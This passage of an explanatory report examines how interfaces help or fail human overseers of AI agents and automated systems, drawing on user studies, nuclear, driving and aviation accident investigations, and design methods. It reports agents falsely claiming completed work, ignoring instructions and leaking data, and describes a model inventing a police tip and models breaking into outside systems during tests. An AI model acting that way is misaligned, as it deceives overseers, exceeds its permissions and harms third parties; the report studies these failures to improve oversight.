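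The plot doesn't reveal every error, though. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without allowing for this can shift every label by one video frame. The program runs without errors and the legs still alternate, but each label describes the wrong moment. Comparing a few labels with the video would be a more direct check.

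The team also argued about how much of the method to give the agent in advance. A sparse prompt exposed the agent's bad assumptions by making it choose the method, but the scientists worried that with a detailed prompt they would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt but cost more to run with the detailed one. Outside a test, giving the agent the solution is fine, and an instruction like "average each fly first" also gives the reviewer something definite to check. However, an expert has to anticipate which steps matter.

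Reviewing the method takes time as well. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that had to find which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. In the fruit-fly task, clicking on the average speed could have revealed that it came from one fly. The idea is sensible, but they report no test of it.

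The fieldwork provides a few instructive cases from people with the expertise and time to look for shortcuts, so it can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. Passi also co-wrote the developer interview study, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence that current tools give overseers too little help.

### Reported failures and experienced failures

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) reports two sets of data on what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, one from the discussion site Reddit and the other from a survey. They measure different things, so they shouldn't be combined.

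The Reddit data consist of 163,487 posts from eight communities, most of them about coding or language models, from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model picked out 4,367 posts that described an agent departing from what its user expected. These posts contained 6,623 complaints, which the researchers sorted into 23 kinds. The most common complaint, at 15%, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Another 13% were about agents ignoring an explicit instruction, 12% about agents departing from the expected course of work, and 10% about agents reporting actions they had not taken. In one example of false reporting, an agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later discovered that one of them was unchanged.

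These percentages describe complaints. People post about what annoys or surprises them, so a user who never discovers the unchanged file won't post about it. The researchers therefore used Reddit only to identify kinds of failure.

In the survey, 73 experienced users each read short scenarios about five of the 23 kinds and said whether they had experienced them. Each kind had 14 to 17 raters. Fifteen of the 17 people asked had experienced an agent giving in to the user against the evidence, but only one of 14 had experienced an agent exposing private information.

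People were more likely to have reported experiencing the kinds of failure that participants rated as easy to notice (a correlation of 0.46). A survey of users therefore can't show whether private information seldom leaks or leaks without the user finding out. The retailer's overseers would have answered "no" to a question about leaks while the agent was sending out other customers' addresses.

Participants also rated more serious failures as harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control as among the most serious and the hardest to notice. If these ratings are accurate, users are more likely to miss the more serious failures. But participants were judging written scenarios, and about half of the ratings came from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating. Those who had experienced it rated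 it as less serious and easier to notice. This could be a selection effect, since only people who noticed a failure can report having experienced it.

Unprompted recall was a poor guide to which failures people had experienced. Before seeing any scenarios, participants were asked to describe a failure of their own, and only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example that qualified. Their examples covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. Neither these recollections nor the Reddit counts correlated measurably with how many people had experienced each kind. For instance, 13 of 16 raters had experienced an agent flattering them or apologising too much, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A company that wants to know what its overseers have seen should show them concrete examples, because a general question about recent problems will produce a short and unrepresentative list.

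Even better questions won't uncover failures that nobody noticed, which is the main limit of every record of overseers at work, from incident logs to interviews. Suppose complaints alert the retailer to 15 missing refunds in a month. If one affected customer in 20 complains, there were 300 missing refunds, and if half of them complain, there were 30. An interface that helped overseers find more missing refunds would also increase the number on record, which could make the agent seem to have got worse. To interpret the trend, the retailer needs to measure what share of failures its overseers find, using seeded failures or random audits.

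### Three months of reviewing a learning assistant

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of oversight as a job in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. They followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course in Germany, which gave its 159 students an AI assistant to discuss exercises with. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The students produced 2,493 interactions, most of which the tutors did not read.

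The researchers were interested in the quality of the work because they thought people stop overseeing well when the job is dull or seems pointless. They attended the tutors' weekly meetings, gave them four questionnaires and held two workshops, one after six weeks and one after twelve.

The tutors had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable, but they called the task "tiring", "boring" and "tedious". One enjoyed catching misbehaviour and described it as "a dopamine hit", but most doubted that their feedback had any effect. One tutor said they "don't know whether it helps". Another called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job is to help students. The tutors mentioned the oversight work less and less in their weekly meetings as the term went on.

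In week 9, the researchers added five features to the interface and made one change to the assistant itself.

| Change | What it did | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose chats, for example by length | Highly valued, and made the work more stimulating |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a chat with a comment for the others | Highly valued, and created "a sense of community" |
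| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Useful, but they wanted comments more often |
| Assistant's behaviour | Revised its instructions once, using the tutors' feedback | Welcome, but they wanted continuous changes |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a chat aside | Little needed, though one tutor used it to get advice from others |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student about a mistake | Allowed more targeted help, but students couldn't reply |

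After the changes, all but one of the tutors reported a greater sense of mastery. The tutors praised peer sharing in the second workshop, but in the questionnaire all but one rated the task as no more connected to other people than before, or less so. The researchers suggest that peer sharing made tutors aware of what had been missing. The tutors still found the work repetitive, and some wanted to group similar chats so that they could give the same feedback once.

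The study can't establish how much any one feature helped, because it made six changes at once and had eight tutors, no comparison group and only about three weeks of use. It also didn't measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes. Making the job less boring is worthwhile in itself, and bored overseers probably miss more mistakes, but a popular feature could also make them miss more.

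Tutors liked the conversation filter, for example, because it let them concentrate on the most interesting chats. But if a student believes the assistant's confident wrong answer, the chat may be short and dull, so tutors who filter for long conversations would miss these hidden failures. It might be fairer to let tutors choose some of their five weekly chats and assign the others at random.

Two of the tutors' complaints had causes outside the interface. The tutors doubted that their feedback had any effect, and they were largely right. The course used it only once in three months, because the lecturer wanted to establish its quality before letting it change the assistant that students used. A progress display could not have helped much because there was so little progress to show. Faas and colleagues conclude that the fault lay in how the course had set up the oversight, and that fixing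 it means acting on what overseers report.

The tutors also had no agreed standard for what the assistant should do. One realised that they had seen a problem in one chat and then the opposite problem in another. Others asked for guidance so that everyone would judge consistently. An interface can show tutors where they disagree and give them somewhere to discuss it, but the people responsible for the course have to make the teaching decisions, such as how much of a solution the assistant should give away.

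Nobody can calculate a hit rate until someone decides which conversations contain a failure. The retailer's missing refund is an easy case, since everyone agrees that a customer who was promised $120 should get it. But if the agent refunds an item returned two days late, one overseer may flag it and another may call it good service, and both are right until the retailer writes down its rule on late returns.

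## Accidents in which the interface hid the failure

After a fatal accident, nobody disputes that something failed. Investigators can recover the logs, question the overseers and work out what the display showed at each moment. Few companies do this for an ordinary missed failure. Official investigators have done it for accidents involving a nuclear power station, a self-driving test car and an airliner. In October 2026, Anthropic published an account of some much less harmful failures by its own models.

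### A light that showed the command

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped. Pressure rose in the cooling system and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but the valve stuck open when the pressure fell. Cooling water escaped through it for about two hours and 22 minutes, according to BTW Media, and roughly half of the core melted.

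The control room had an indicator light for this valve, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, as the President's Commission on the accident reported in 1979. The operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. The sociologist Charles Perrow writes in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that the light had recently been added to warn operators if the valve failed to close.

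The display did not directly show the valve's position or the flow through it. The indirect signs included a hot drain pipe, falling pressure, and rising radiation and water levels in the reactor building. The operators discounted the hot pipe because a leaking valve had already been heating it before the accident. The gauges for the tank that caught the escaping water were on the back of the control panel. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room.

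The most damaging reading, a high water level in the pressuriser, was accurate. The level in this tank, which is connected to the reactor, was high because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into it. The operators had learned in training to avoid overfilling the tank, so they cut back emergency cooling while the reactor was running short of water.

It isn't clear that anyone diagnosed the fault before fixing it. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing a backup valve on the same pipe, and that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required plants to show the position of such valves directly, either with a sensor on the valve or by measuring flow in the pipe behind it.

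### A warning 0.2 seconds before impact

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the collision in its 2019 report.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving into the car's path.

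The operator got no sign of this confusion. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second to avoid needless emergency stops. The audible warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

At 44 mph, the car was covering almost 20 metres a second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the software's limit, it needed about 28 metres to stop. If a person takes 1.5 seconds to react, the alert had to come at least 2.9 seconds before impact for the car to stop in time. The software had detected an object well before then. However, someone looking up from a phone might need more than 1.5 seconds to react.

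It's harder to say what should have triggered the alert. Labels may change often for parked cars and roadside bushes, even though the changes look ominous in the log of a fatal crash. If they do, an operator warned of every change would soon start ignoring the warnings, as people did in the experiments on false alarms.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each test car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's past positions when its label changed. It also stopped disabling Volvo's built-in emergency braking during self-driving. These changes made the car less dependent on the operator but didn't show the operator the software's uncertainty.

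### An alert that could not sound

The Boeing 737 MAX has two vanes near its nose that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. Software called MCAS pushed the nose down when this angle became dangerously high. It relied on one vane at a time, so a faulty vane could make it push the nose down during normal flight. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

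Boeing intended every 737 MAX to alert pilots when the readings from its two angle-of-attack vanes differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. By mistake, the software enabled this alert only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. The alert therefore didn't work on about 80% of the fleet, including both aircraft that crashed. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that Boeing had discovered the mistake in 2017 and postponed the correction until 2020. Boeing did not tell the regulator or the airlines until after the first crash.

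On the Lion Air aircraft, the left vane read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages showed that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Nothing on the display identified the vanes as the source.

The missing alert may have mattered most during maintenance. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew switched off the electric motor through which MCAS acted and landed safely. They logged the airspeed and altitude messages. Mechanics then worked on the air-pressure system and cleaned an electrical connector, but neither job involved the faulty vane. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) lists the inactive alert among nine contributing factors, because the crew could not report it and the mechanics could not use it to find the vane.

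Investigators found the bad readings in the flight recorder data. Before the aircraft returned to service in late 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration required MCAS to compare both vanes and limited how strongly and how often it could act. The agency also required a working alert on every aircraft and simulator training for pilots.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a website where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but it had invented the sighting. The model was taking part in an automated test in which it made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the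 instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or "submit anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms.

The tip left a transcript at Anthropic, an entry in the police site's tip records and a notification email in a police spam folder. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), nobody at the police department reviewed the tip, and neither organisation knew about it for ten weeks. The transcript contained the whole failure in plain English, so a clearer or more detailed trace would have made no difference.

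Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, five days after the tip, but it was looking for a different problem. Its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, so the review started with those tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* reports that the first search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed one break-in, and that Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million. At a minute each, a person would need about eight million hours to read them all, so software has to choose which ones people see.

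The software's search criteria then determine what people can find. In late August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described monitors that searched transcripts for models escaping from their test environments. The false tip involved no escape, because the test was supposed to have web access and the form accepted the text normally. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic looked for milder incidents only after searching the wider set of transcripts for more cases as severe as the break-ins. Putting the most dangerous cases first was reasonable, but it meant that Anthropic reached this seemingly low-risk test only near the end.

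Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and stopped the test the same day. It told the police on 7 October and published its report two days later. Detection took 72 days, and reporting took another nine. Anthropic, quoted by Novaknown, explained the nine days by saying it told the police as soon as it had finished its technical review. That may explain why a full account took so long, but a short notice on 28 September would have let the police find and remove the tip. The police put the whole delay at two months and called it "unacceptable".

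The spam filter kept the tip away from investigators, but this was partly luck. The police haven't explained why the filter caught it, and a filter that hides a false tip without anyone checking could also hide a real one. Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content for its task. Even if that is true, a detective who opened the tip would have seen what looked like a witness statement.

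Anthropic has since added a validation step to its tests, suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations and started changing how it trains its models. The US government now requires AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

### From relief valves to refunds

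The agent's trace at the retailer can mislead operators much as the light at Three Mile Island did. It may show "refund issued" when the agent has only sent a request to the payment system, and the bank could still reject that request. The screen should therefore show the refund as unconfirmed until the payment record arrives. Perrow's detail about the light is a useful warning because someone had noticed that operators needed to know whether the valve had closed, but the light added to solve this still showed them only the command.

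The Tempe case is harder to turn into a design rule. An agent may switch between two customers' orders several times before settling on one, and its final message will usually omit this. The interface should show the overseer only doubt that is still unresolved when the agent is about to take an expensive or irreversible action, for example when two orders still fit the customer's description and the agent is about to refund one. Showing every switch would produce far too many alerts. The retailer would need to test how often such doubt accompanies a real mistake.

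On most 737 MAX aircraft, the lack of an alert gave no information about whether there was a failure, but pilots and mechanics had no way of knowing this. A list of installed checks would not have helped, because Boeing's documents described the alert as present. The retailer can avoid this problem by regularly sending a deliberate failure through the live system, such as a test refund with no matching payment, and confirming that an alert reaches the overseer's screen.

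Staffing may have mattered as well as display in the case of Anthropic's transcripts, because even a complete record is no protection until a person or program looks at it. Reviewing a small random sample of transcripts from every kind of test, including those considered safe, would have given low-risk tests some attention in July, though it probably wouldn't have caught this tip, given the sampling arithmetic.

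### Causes outside the interface

None of these failures came from the interface alone.

| Case | Interface | Training, staffing and procedures | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The light showed the command | Training emphasised the danger of overfilling | The valve stuck open |
| Tempe | No warning until 0.2 seconds before impact | One operator, distracted and poorly supervised | The software discarded past positions and delayed braking |
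| 737 MAX | The vane alert was inactive | Manuals did not explain MCAS to pilots | MCAS relied on one vane |
| Philadelphia | Early searches targeted break-ins | Instructions allowed form submissions | The test had live web access |

Investigators weighed these causes differently. The President's Commission called the operators' inappropriate actions the major factor that turned a minor incident at Three Mile Island into a serious accident. But it traced those actions to poor training, unclear procedures, the control room's design and a failure to learn from earlier incidents, and concluded that such an accident was "eventually inevitable". The NTSB named the Tempe operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Her behaviour is unsurprising given the complacency experiments, since she was supervising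 a car that usually drove itself well.

The separation matters because the best remedy for a bad display may be to rely on it less. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the collision with its own emergency braking switched on. With no help from the operator, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Similarly, the retailer could stop its agent from confirming any refund until the bank has accepted the payment. This would prevent many of the failures its overseer now has to find, whereas a clearer refund screen would only make them easier to spot.

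Interface changes can also fail if designers test one signal in isolation. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded when MCAS moved the nose unexpectedly, but had not simulated a faulty vane as the cause, so the pilots didn't face the shaking column and the airspeed and altitude messages that came with the real fault. A test of the refund alert should include the other alerts and customer complaints that a payment failure would trigger at the same time.

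### Hindsight

An accident report is written after the outcome is known, which can make the warning signs seem clearer than they were. Caplan, Posner and Cheney showed a related effect in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991) by asking 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When the researchers changed the injury from temporary to permanent, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

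Operators at Three Mile Island had often seen the drain pipe hot when the valve was closed, so they could learn little from seeing it hot again during the accident. The hot pipe is obvious evidence to a reader who already knows that the valve was open. To judge the crew fairly, a reader would also need to know how often the same sign had appeared when nothing was wrong, and accident reports seldom give that figure.

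Hindsight is less of a problem for claims about the interface itself, because an engineer could have checked them before the accident. The light was wired to the command sent to the valve, and an engineer could have seen this before the valve ever stuck. More than a year before the first crash, Boeing discovered that its alert was inactive. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling water. They discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, which was running at low power, was unharmed. An engineer at the company that had designed both plants urged it to warn other operators, but the warning had not gone out by March 1979.

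The charge is stronger in the Philadelphia case. It's easy to see now that the instructions should have forbidden submitting forms to the police, but before July someone writing a short list of prohibitions could easily have overlooked this. Forbidding all form submissions would have covered the case without anyone having to foresee it, but it would also have made the test less realistic.

### What a case can prove

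A detailed case proves that a failure mechanism can occur. These cases show that trained operators can mistake a sign that a command was sent for a sign that it was carried out, and that an alert can be missing from most of a fleet without anyone soon noticing. A team can seed each of these failures in its own system and check whether the interface exposes it.

But a case can't show how often the mechanism occurs, because investigators don't count the times when the valve closed properly and the light gave the right impression. Rijo notes that Anthropic's report also leaves out the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs in which models behaved this way. The false tip might be one of a handful in millions of runs, or there might be many more that the search hasn't found.

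A case also can't settle whether a different interface would have prevented the harm. A direct indicator might have led the crew at Three Mile Island to close the backup valve within minutes, or they might have overlooked it among the alarms. Boeing maintained that the missing vane alert would have given pilots only supplementary information, and the alert would not have stopped MCAS. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight landed safely without it, so the display didn't make a crash unavoidable, but one safe landing can't establish how many other crews would have managed the same.

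The only way to find out whether a new design works is to test it, but the failure that prompted the design is an easy test to pass. Anthropic says its new monitoring tool blocked every case described in its October report, but the company already knew about all of those cases.

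## Prototyping and specifying an oversight interface

A team that wants an interface to expose failures nobody has seen yet has to decide how much to specify in advance and how much to learn from prototypes. A specification states what the interface must show and do, and is written before anyone builds it. With prototypes, the team watches people use early versions and changes them. Software engineers have argued for decades about which should come first, but mostly over cost and convenience.

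### The case for specifying first

A prototype trial can reveal only the problems that occur during it. If the retailer's agent pays the wrong customer once in 50,000 actions, nobody trying out the prototype will see that case or complain that the screen leaves out the account holder's name. An engineer who lists everything that can go wrong with a refund could identify the case in an afternoon, and would then have to specify what information would reveal it. This exercise might also have exposed the mistake in the indicator light at Three Mile Island, because "show whether the valve is closed" and "show whether the valve has received the signal to close" are plainly different requirements.

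Precise writing also prompts questions. *Specify First or Build First?*, Kwan and Berry's survey of research on requirements, describes an experiment at British Aerospace in which two teams specified a gateway that decides whether to send messages over a secure or an insecure line. One team used ordinary methods, and the other also used a formal mathematical notation. The formal team sent the customer about 60 questions and the conventional team about 40. Going by the published percentages, about eight of the formal team's questions concerned exceptional conditions, compared with about three of the other team's. The experiment had only two teams, and a count of questions doesn't show which team built the better gateway. But questions about exceptional conditions lead a designer to consider what the screen should show if the bank never replies.

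Late corrections are also expensive. Kwan and Berry cite a 1981 estimate that fixing an error after release costs about 200 times as much as fixing it while writing the requirements. Across 25 NASA projects, costs overran by as much as 165% when the initial study took 4% of the development budget, and by as little as 20% when it took 23%. But a longer study also produces a better cost estimate, which reduces the overrun even if the product is no better.

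A mathematical proof can establish that the requirements in a specification don't contradict each other, but not that an overseer needs what they describe. Engineers wrote such proofs about the specification of a British system that shows the limits for operating helicopters from ships. The proofs found 16% of all recorded faults and took 2.5% of the effort. Tests of the whole system later found another 21.5%, most of which traced back to the requirements.

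### The case for prototyping

People often can't say what they need from a display until they have tried to work with one. An overseer asked in a meeting whether "refund pending" is clear will probably say yes. But when overseers use the display, one may take it to mean that the bank has accepted the payment, and another that nobody has sent it yet. Kwan and Berry consider user interfaces especially important to prototype, because written requirements describe human interaction with computers poorly.

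One project in their survey shows how hard it is to compare the two methods. Developers of an information display for British air traffic control specified most of its parts formally and one part informally. After delivery, the informal part needed 0.27 changes per module, compared with 0.12 for the formal parts. The difference could come from the method, the type of software or both, because the informal part was the user interface, where people are most likely to ask for changes once they see the product.

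Repeated revision improves ordinary usability. In *Iterative User-Interface Design* (1993), Jakob Nielsen followed four interfaces through several versions and found a median improvement of 38% per revision, and 165% from first version to last. In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results* (2010), Steven Dow and colleagues asked novice designers to make web advertisements. One group got feedback on several versions at once, and the other got it after each version. Both groups made the same number of versions, but the first group's final advertisements drew more clicks and better ratings. A team designing an oversight interface might therefore benefit from trying three rough layouts before polishing one. But more clicks on an advertisement don't show that the method would help overseers catch more failures, and neither study involved failures that looked like success.

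### Nine student teams and one small program

The best-known direct comparison is a 1982 experiment that Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984) describe in *Prototyping Versus Specifying*. Seven student teams each had ten weeks to write the same program, which estimates the cost of software projects. Four teams had to write requirements and design specifications first. The other three had to demonstrate a prototype by about the halfway point instead. The experimenters then tried each product and rated it from 0 to 10 on four qualities.

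In 1990, five students in two teams at Aalborg University in Denmark built the same program using a mixture of prototyping and specifying. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995) give the averages for both experiments in *Prototyping and Specifying*.

| Average per team | Specifying (4 teams) | Prototyping (3 teams) | Mixed (2 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 | 743 |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 | 4,786 |
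| Functionality | 6.1 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Robustness | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| Ease of use | 3.3 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Ease of learning | 3.7 | 4.9 | 6.0 |

In the first experiment, the prototyping teams spent about 45% less effort and wrote about 40% less code than the specifying teams. Their products were rated higher for ease of use and ease of learning, but lower for functionality and robustness (protection against crashes and lost data). The four ratings added up to almost the same total for both groups. The specifying teams produced more coherent designs whose parts were easier to fit together.

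The difference in effort is probably exaggerated. The prototyping teams worked 45% fewer hours in total, but they were slightly smaller, and the difference per person was about a third. They also had more programming experience, averaging 53 months compared with 36 for the specifying teams. The people who ran the experiment also rated the products. With three teams on one side and four on the other, one gifted student could have shifted the averages.

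Both sets of strengths matter in an oversight interface. A screen that silently drops a payment record creates a hidden failure of its own, and an overseer can miss a record that is there if the screen is hard to read. According to Kwan and Berry, specifying teams in the experiment tended to welcome a new feature as just one more sentence in the document, whereas prototyping teams would add it if they had time. This difference in attitude seems very relevant here, because an extra warning also takes only one sentence to specify, but overseers then have to look at it every day.

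The Aalborg teams followed the Spiral Model, which Boehm published in 1988. In each round, a team sets its goals, identifies the uncertainties that most threaten the project, and writes a specification or builds a prototype to reduce them. It then reviews the result and plans the next round.

The mixed products scored highest on everything, but the comparison is not fair. The Aalborg students had better computers, built graphical interfaces, had fewer other courses and helped design the experiment. Two of the three raters were their supervisors. Mathiassen and colleagues accept that the absolute scores are hard to compare and put more weight on the pattern, in which robustness was the weakest point of the prototyped products and the strongest of the mixed ones.

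The students' diaries are less encouraging. The students judged risks mainly by intuition and experience, and kept discovering new ones as they worked. Intuition may be good enough for a cost calculator, where the main risk is an awkward menu, but it's a poor way to find a failure that looks like success. An oversight team therefore needs a more systematic method for identifying risks.

Mathiassen and colleagues also suggest why mixing should help. Simplifying a problem on paper creates doubt about whether the simplification is true, and only a trial can settle that. Trials produce many new observations, which then need analysis to put them in order. This explanation fits the retailer's case well, but nine small student projects can hardly confirm a general principle.

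Kwan and Berry found too few studies to generalise about either method, and wrote that nobody had studied the two combined. They overlooked the Aalborg experiment, but one more study with two teams would not have changed their conclusion. The industrial data in their survey are correlations. For example, among 29 software projects from 2000 and 2001, those with early prototypes had fewer defects and higher productivity, but the teams that chose to prototype may have differed in other ways.

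None of this research concerned AI. A few of the surveyed systems were safety-critical, but the studies counted software faults, not failures that an operator overlooked. The studies support combining the methods, because each finds problems the other misses, but they don't show how an oversight team should divide its time between them.

### Why ordinary trials miss rare failures

Usability teams often test a design with about five people, which is enough to find problems that most users run into. A problem that arises in 1% of sessions has only a 4.9% chance of appearing at least once in five sessions. Raising that chance to 95% would take 299 sessions.

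Ordinary test sessions are even less likely to reveal a flaw in how the screen shows a rare failure, because the failure has to occur and the overseer then has to misread it. Suppose the failure arises in 1% of sessions and half of overseers would misread it. Five ordinary sessions would then have a 2.5% chance of revealing the flaw. If the team seeds the failure in every session, the chance rises to 97%.

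Seeding therefore turns a nearly useless trial into a good one, but only for failures that somebody has thought of. So a prototyping team needs a list of hazards before its first trial, even if it writes no other part of the specification.

### Anticipating an AI system's errors

Designers seldom draw up such a list. For *fAIlureNotes*, Moore, Liao and Subramonyam (2023) interviewed ten designers, researchers and product managers who worked on AI products. They rarely looked for the model's failures in advance because they lacked the time, technical knowledge and tools. Several released a first version fairly quickly and relied on complaints and error logs, which do not help with failures that nobody notices.

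Designers have often prototyped AI interfaces without any AI. In a Wizard of Oz study, a person secretly plays the part of the system. This takes little work, but the person rarely reproduces the system's real mistakes. An overseer testing such a prototype might never see a confident report of a refund that was never issued.

Moore and colleagues built a tool that lets designers work with the actual model. The designer chooses a situation from user research, marks what the model should recognise in a picture, runs the model and sees where its output differs from the marks. In a test with practitioners, the tool was better for judging a model's fit to a particular use than the interactive documentation that usually accompanies a model. The tool handles only image recognition, but the retailer could apply the same procedure to its agent. Someone would write down what the bank's records should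 contain after each of 100 customer requests, run the agent in a test environment, and compare the resulting records with the expected ones. The mismatches would make realistic seeded failures.

In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) start earlier, when a team decides what to build. They compare the performance a task requires with the performance a model can realistically reach. Moderate accuracy is fine for transcribing voicemail, because the recipient can guess the odd wrong word, but not for transcribing a court case. They derived seven matrices from 774 AI applications, including 261 cases of harm. A team can place its idea on these matrices to see where the gap between required and realistic performance is dangerous.

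For the retailer, drafting a reply that an employee will read needs only moderate performance, while sending an irreversible payment needs near perfection. If no model is that reliable, it may be sensible to limit what the agent can do, so that the interface has one less failure to reveal. Saxena and colleagues tried their matrices only on six case studies that they analysed themselves, so it is unclear whether other teams would foresee more harm by using the matrices. The harmful cases came from databases and research on known incidents, which contain only failures that somebody noticed.

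### Twelve graders design a screen

Overseers can help design the interface. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops, each with three people who had experience grading in computer science or psychology. In the first session, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

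Participants were instructed to check the system's work and think about how to approach the job. Most still graded every answer themselves, then compared their grade with the AI's, and found this slow and frustrating. One participant blamed the layout, which looked like an ordinary pile of exams and brought back old grading habits. A 20-minute test with printed sheets revealed this problem, which writing a specification probably would not have.

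In the second session, the groups made paper mock-ups of a better interface. All four wanted to sort or group the answers so they could concentrate on a subset. They also added confidence scores, highlighted passages, progress bars and reminders to take a break. One group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers, and another added a penguin that danced when a student had done well.

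Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade because it would encourage people to regrade everything. That makes sense for exams, where the overseer's job was to find the important cases among many. But without a similar button, the retailer would lack the record it needs of which refunds a person has examined.

The requests for confidence scores carry a larger risk. One participant wanted to start with the answers about which the AI was least confident. This would help find errors made with low confidence, but confident errors would be reviewed last. The experiment with nurses also gives reason to fear that a high score would mislead an overseer who did open the case. Before adding confidence scores to the interface, the retailer should test them on seeded failures in which the agent is confident and wrong.

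Faas and colleagues combined the results with research on job satisfaction into twelve considerations, such as giving overseers varied work and showing them what their corrections achieved. They warn that some of these conflict. For example, a friendly, human-like AI might make the work more pleasant but the overseer more biased. The workshops didn't measure how many wrong grades participants caught with any design, so the mock-ups are best treated as ideas to test. The same group's later study of tutors tried some similar features in a real course, but didn't measure this either.

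### A combined process for the refund agent

The retailer could combine the two methods in six steps: a hazard analysis, a list of information requirements, prototypes with seeded failures, revision, a test on unseen failures, and monitoring after release.

STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is an established method of hazard analysis. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, such as a customer losing money or privacy. It then asks how each action the agent can perform could lead to a loss. The agent might fail to act when it should, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop an action too soon or continue it too long.

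For the action "pay a refund", these questions quickly reveal failures other than a missing payment. The agent could pay the wrong person, tell the customer before the bank has accepted the payment, or pay again each time the customer writes. The team should include people from payments and customer service, because engineers may not know that a bank can reject a payment two days after accepting it.

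**Information requirements.** For each hazard, the team writes down why it might look like success and what an overseer would need to see.

| Hazard | Why it looks like success | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed refund never paid | The customer gets a polite confirmation | The bank's status for that payment |
| Refund paid twice | Each payment is valid by itself | All payments for the order, with their total |
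| Refund sent to the wrong person | The amount is correct | The account holder and the buyer, side by side |
| Message contains another customer's address | The reply answers the question | Any address in the message that isn't in this customer's record |

A useful requirement is specific enough that an interface can fail to meet it. Anything the team built would satisfy "The screen shows relevant payment information." A better version is: "For every confirmed refund, the screen shows whether the bank has accepted the payment, rejected it or has no record of it, and when the system last checked." Writing this requirement also prompts the team to decide what the screen should show if the connection to the bank is down. It should show "not checked" rather than a blank space.

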